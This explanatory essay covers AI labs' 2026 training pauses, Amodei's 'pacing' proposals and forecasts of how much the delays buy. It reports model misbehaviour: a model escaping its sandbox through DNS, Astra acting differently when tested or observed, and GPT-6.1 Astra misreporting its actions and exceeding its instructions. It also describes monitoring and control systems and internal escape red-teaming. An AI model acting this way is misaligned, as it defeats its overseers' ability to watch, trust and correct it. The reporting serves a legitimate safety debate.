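On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. Sam Altman said that progress had become extremely rapid and that OpenAI needed to meet the right standards for the abilities it now faced. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that he wanted the whole industry to share safety standards, but that OpenAI acted alone for the time being.

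Engineers used the time to isolate untrusted code, restrict network access and attack their own systems to find weaknesses. They also extended automatic monitoring to more of the models' tool use. OpenAI wants an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI said the stricter standards had delayed frontier research at significant cost.

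Safety researchers probably lost time too. Many projects had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, but some of it evidently still had to wait.

The pause did more for security than for alignment. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers warned that they could not judge Astra's safety, but OpenAI released it anyway.

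On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because one of them had reached the internet. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* explains that the model exploited a configuration mistake and contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. August's security work had therefore left a gap, but another model that monitors training detected the activity. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

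OpenAI has since introduced a system called Control Room, which has to approve each request to a model in its research clusters. Staff or a monitoring model can use it to stop a task within 35 seconds, and if Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of the company's strongest models also constantly try to escape from its systems so that engineers can find the remaining gaps.

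During the September pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra, and more likely to go beyond its instructions without asking. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base model, so cancelling the release protected users without stopping the research.

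### Amodei's argument for pacing

Dario Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, between OpenAI's announcements of its two pauses. He uses "pacing" to mean building AI slowly enough for companies to align and safeguard each model and for outsiders to check the work, rather than halting training.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers had no good use for the time. The models of that period could not deceive much or act coherently as agents, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now sees so much value in an extra year or two because current models can do these things and researchers can learn from them.

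He also warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He would use the extra time to improve alignment, study what happens inside models, test them for longer and make fewer operational mistakes. The public would also have more time to debate how to use AI.

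Amodei proposed three steps for gaining a year or two, and did not claim that one company could do it alone. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with almost the same access as employees. Democratic countries and their companies would then coordinate limits on progress, and finally try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

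In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers build it and how societies govern it. He concludes that a careful company can reduce the risk by building AI itself and getting others to copy its precautions, which he calls a "race to the top". He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

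Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi found no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or of how he would find out if he were wrong. thezvi also asked whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone, since that would remove the objection about authoritarian states and leave only the other two.

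### What Anthropic delayed

The second essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if the security work isn't good enough by January, and smaller research projects continue in the meantime.

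Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. One aim was to make it harder to steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

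As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. It can use the model for alignment and security research immediately. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

### How six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate how much Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The forecasters assumed that the pretraining run would start six weeks late and that the company's other research would continue.

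That assumption explains most of the difference. As in a longer pause, training methods keep improving during the delay, and the big run can use those improvements when it starts. Researchers can also use the chips reserved for that run for something else. Anthropic does lose the new model's help with research during those weeks. If the new model would have made research 6% faster, Anthropic would lose about two and a half days of progress over six weeks. The 6% figure is only an illustration of how a long delay to one training run can have a small effect on overall progress.

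Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was measuring Anthropic's position against its rivals, whereas the AI Futures Project was measuring when AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic could release its next model six weeks late and lose customers without much changing the date when somebody builds a dangerous model. Amodei and the AI Futures Project may still disagree about how much the continuing research matters. Amodei says it will make up for part of the delay but by no means all, while the AI Futures Project's figure implies that it will make up for about 94%.

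OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree on a ceiling for how well their pretrained models predict text. He noted that such a ceiling would not cover advances outside pretraining, and any limit that applies only to pretraining has the same weakness. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the ceiling would help, but less than other ways of pacing.

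The 14-day wait could have a much larger effect than the six-week delay, even though it sounds like a smaller concession. Lifland expects that if the wait applied throughout the period in which AI speeds up AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the same model, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

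A two-week wait can add up to more than two weeks if it is repeated. As a simplified example, suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 weeks to develop. The next three then take 6, 3 and 1.5 weeks, so the fourth is ready after 22.5 weeks. If the company has to wait two weeks before using each model for research, it works at half the possible speed during each wait and loses one week. The fourth model comes after three waits, so it is three weeks late. The company has to wait again for every important model, whereas the training delay happens only once.

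Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days. They conclude that Amodei's proposals, in their current form, would not gain the year or two he hopes for. Lifland's estimates for a 60–90-day wait are similar, and he favors a longer one.

### What the delays are worth in researcher-years

At the 2025 headcount of 600 technical safety researchers, multiplying people by time gives these figures:

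| Delay | Time gained | Researcher-years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's training delay, if nothing made up for it | 6 weeks | 69 |
| The same delay, by the AI Futures Project's estimate | 2–3 days | 3–5 |
| A 14-day wait throughout the period | 2–4 weeks | 23–46 |
| A 60–90-day wait throughout the period | 2–5 months | 100–250 |
| The extra time Amodei hopes for | 1–2 years | 600–1,200 |

Moving staff probably adds more safety work than the training delay does. If 100 people move from capability research to safety work for six weeks, that adds about 12 researcher-years, and if they stay for a year, it adds 100. Some of them will work on security rather than alignment, and most will need time to learn the subject. But their move should also slow capability research, an effect that the 2–3 day estimate doesn't seem to include.

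The table gives equal weight to every researcher and every week. Most of the 600 researchers don't work at Anthropic and can't study its unreleased models. The count is also out of date, and it leaves out AI agents, which now do some of the research. OpenAI's August pause showed that stopping the wrong computers can interrupt the people who are supposed to use the extra time.

A more serious omission is the order of events. If Anthropic had started training in November, thieves might have stolen the new model's weights before engineers secured them. Fixing the security first removes that risk, even if dangerous AI arrives on the same day it otherwise would have. OpenAI's pauses were useful in the same way, because a model that can break out of its test environment is less dangerous if engineers repair the environment before its training starts. Researcher-years measure progress on an unsolved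 problem, but much of the work during these pauses was on security problems that engineers already knew how to fix.

### The case for acting alone

Amodei's main argument for acting alone is that others copy good practice. When recruits accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the policy. The promise about outside evaluators is better evidence than his own account. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI made the same promise soon after Anthropic did in September. thezvi points out that neither company has given the evaluators everything an employee would see, because both have trade secrets to protect. So a rival may be more willing to copy the promise than to give evaluators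 full access.

There is less evidence that companies copy each other's pauses. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new top model until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It also delayed its next pretraining run, but Amodei attributed the delay to Anthropic's own standards, not to OpenAI's restraint. A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied with a proposal for flexible limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people.

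A better reason for short pauses is that they give companies practice. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly because Anthropic will learn how to carry out a pause. Before OpenAI's pauses, probably few people knew which projects would have to stop or how long it would take to restart them safely. Control Room will make the next stop faster, including one that a government orders.

A pause can also build trust, but only if outsiders can check that it happened. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to the next stage of training anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a 26 October filing for its share sale. A false statement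 in the filing could have legal consequences, so even this sceptical writer believes that Anthropic delayed something. Evaluators inside the company could determine whether the pause was real if they had enough access.

### The case against acting alone

Rodriguez explains the usual objection to pausing, which is that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and attract its customers, investors and best researchers. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that intense competition pressures companies not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing everyone. Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

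In the long run, the most careful companies could lose their influence over how others build AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want any government measures to avoid putting more cautious developers at a disadvantage, but companies that pause voluntarily have no such protection.

RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, used rough numbers to compare a long pause by Anthropic with a short one. In his example, things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic is the first to build very powerful AI, but only 60% if a rival is. If Anthropic has a 50% chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. If a long pause cut Anthropic's chance of being first to 25%, it would have to use the pause to raise its own 80% to 100% to bring the overall chance back to 70%. If a short pause cut its chance of being first only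 to 48%, raising the 80% to 81% would be enough.

By this reasoning, a company can often justify pausing alone for a short time, but seldom for a long time. This reasoning depends on Anthropic being right that it is safer than its rivals. Staff at every company may believe this about their own company, and if they do, most of them are wrong. If Anthropic's rivals were just as careful, letting them go first would not reduce safety, and even a long pause would be worthwhile.

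It is hard to tell how much ground the companies lost in 2026. OpenAI reported significant costs. In October, Amodei said that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. But the delay announced in November did not stop the company from selling its existing models. Its shares rose by about 7% on the day the news spread, though funds that follow a share index also had to buy them that day. A delay that postpones dangerous AI by two or three days does a company little harm partly because it changes so little, so the rise in the share price is weak evidence of how much harm a year's delay would do.

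Foreign competition may be less of an obstacle to pausing than companies fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American progress. This supports Kokotajlo's point that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. These estimates are more useful to a government than to a single company, because if one company pauses alone, an American rival a few weeks behind can take the lead without copying anything.

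Lifland would start with a far more ambitious pause, covering all AI research and development, partly to show China that America is serious before the two negotiate. Short pauses haven't persuaded either government so far. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.
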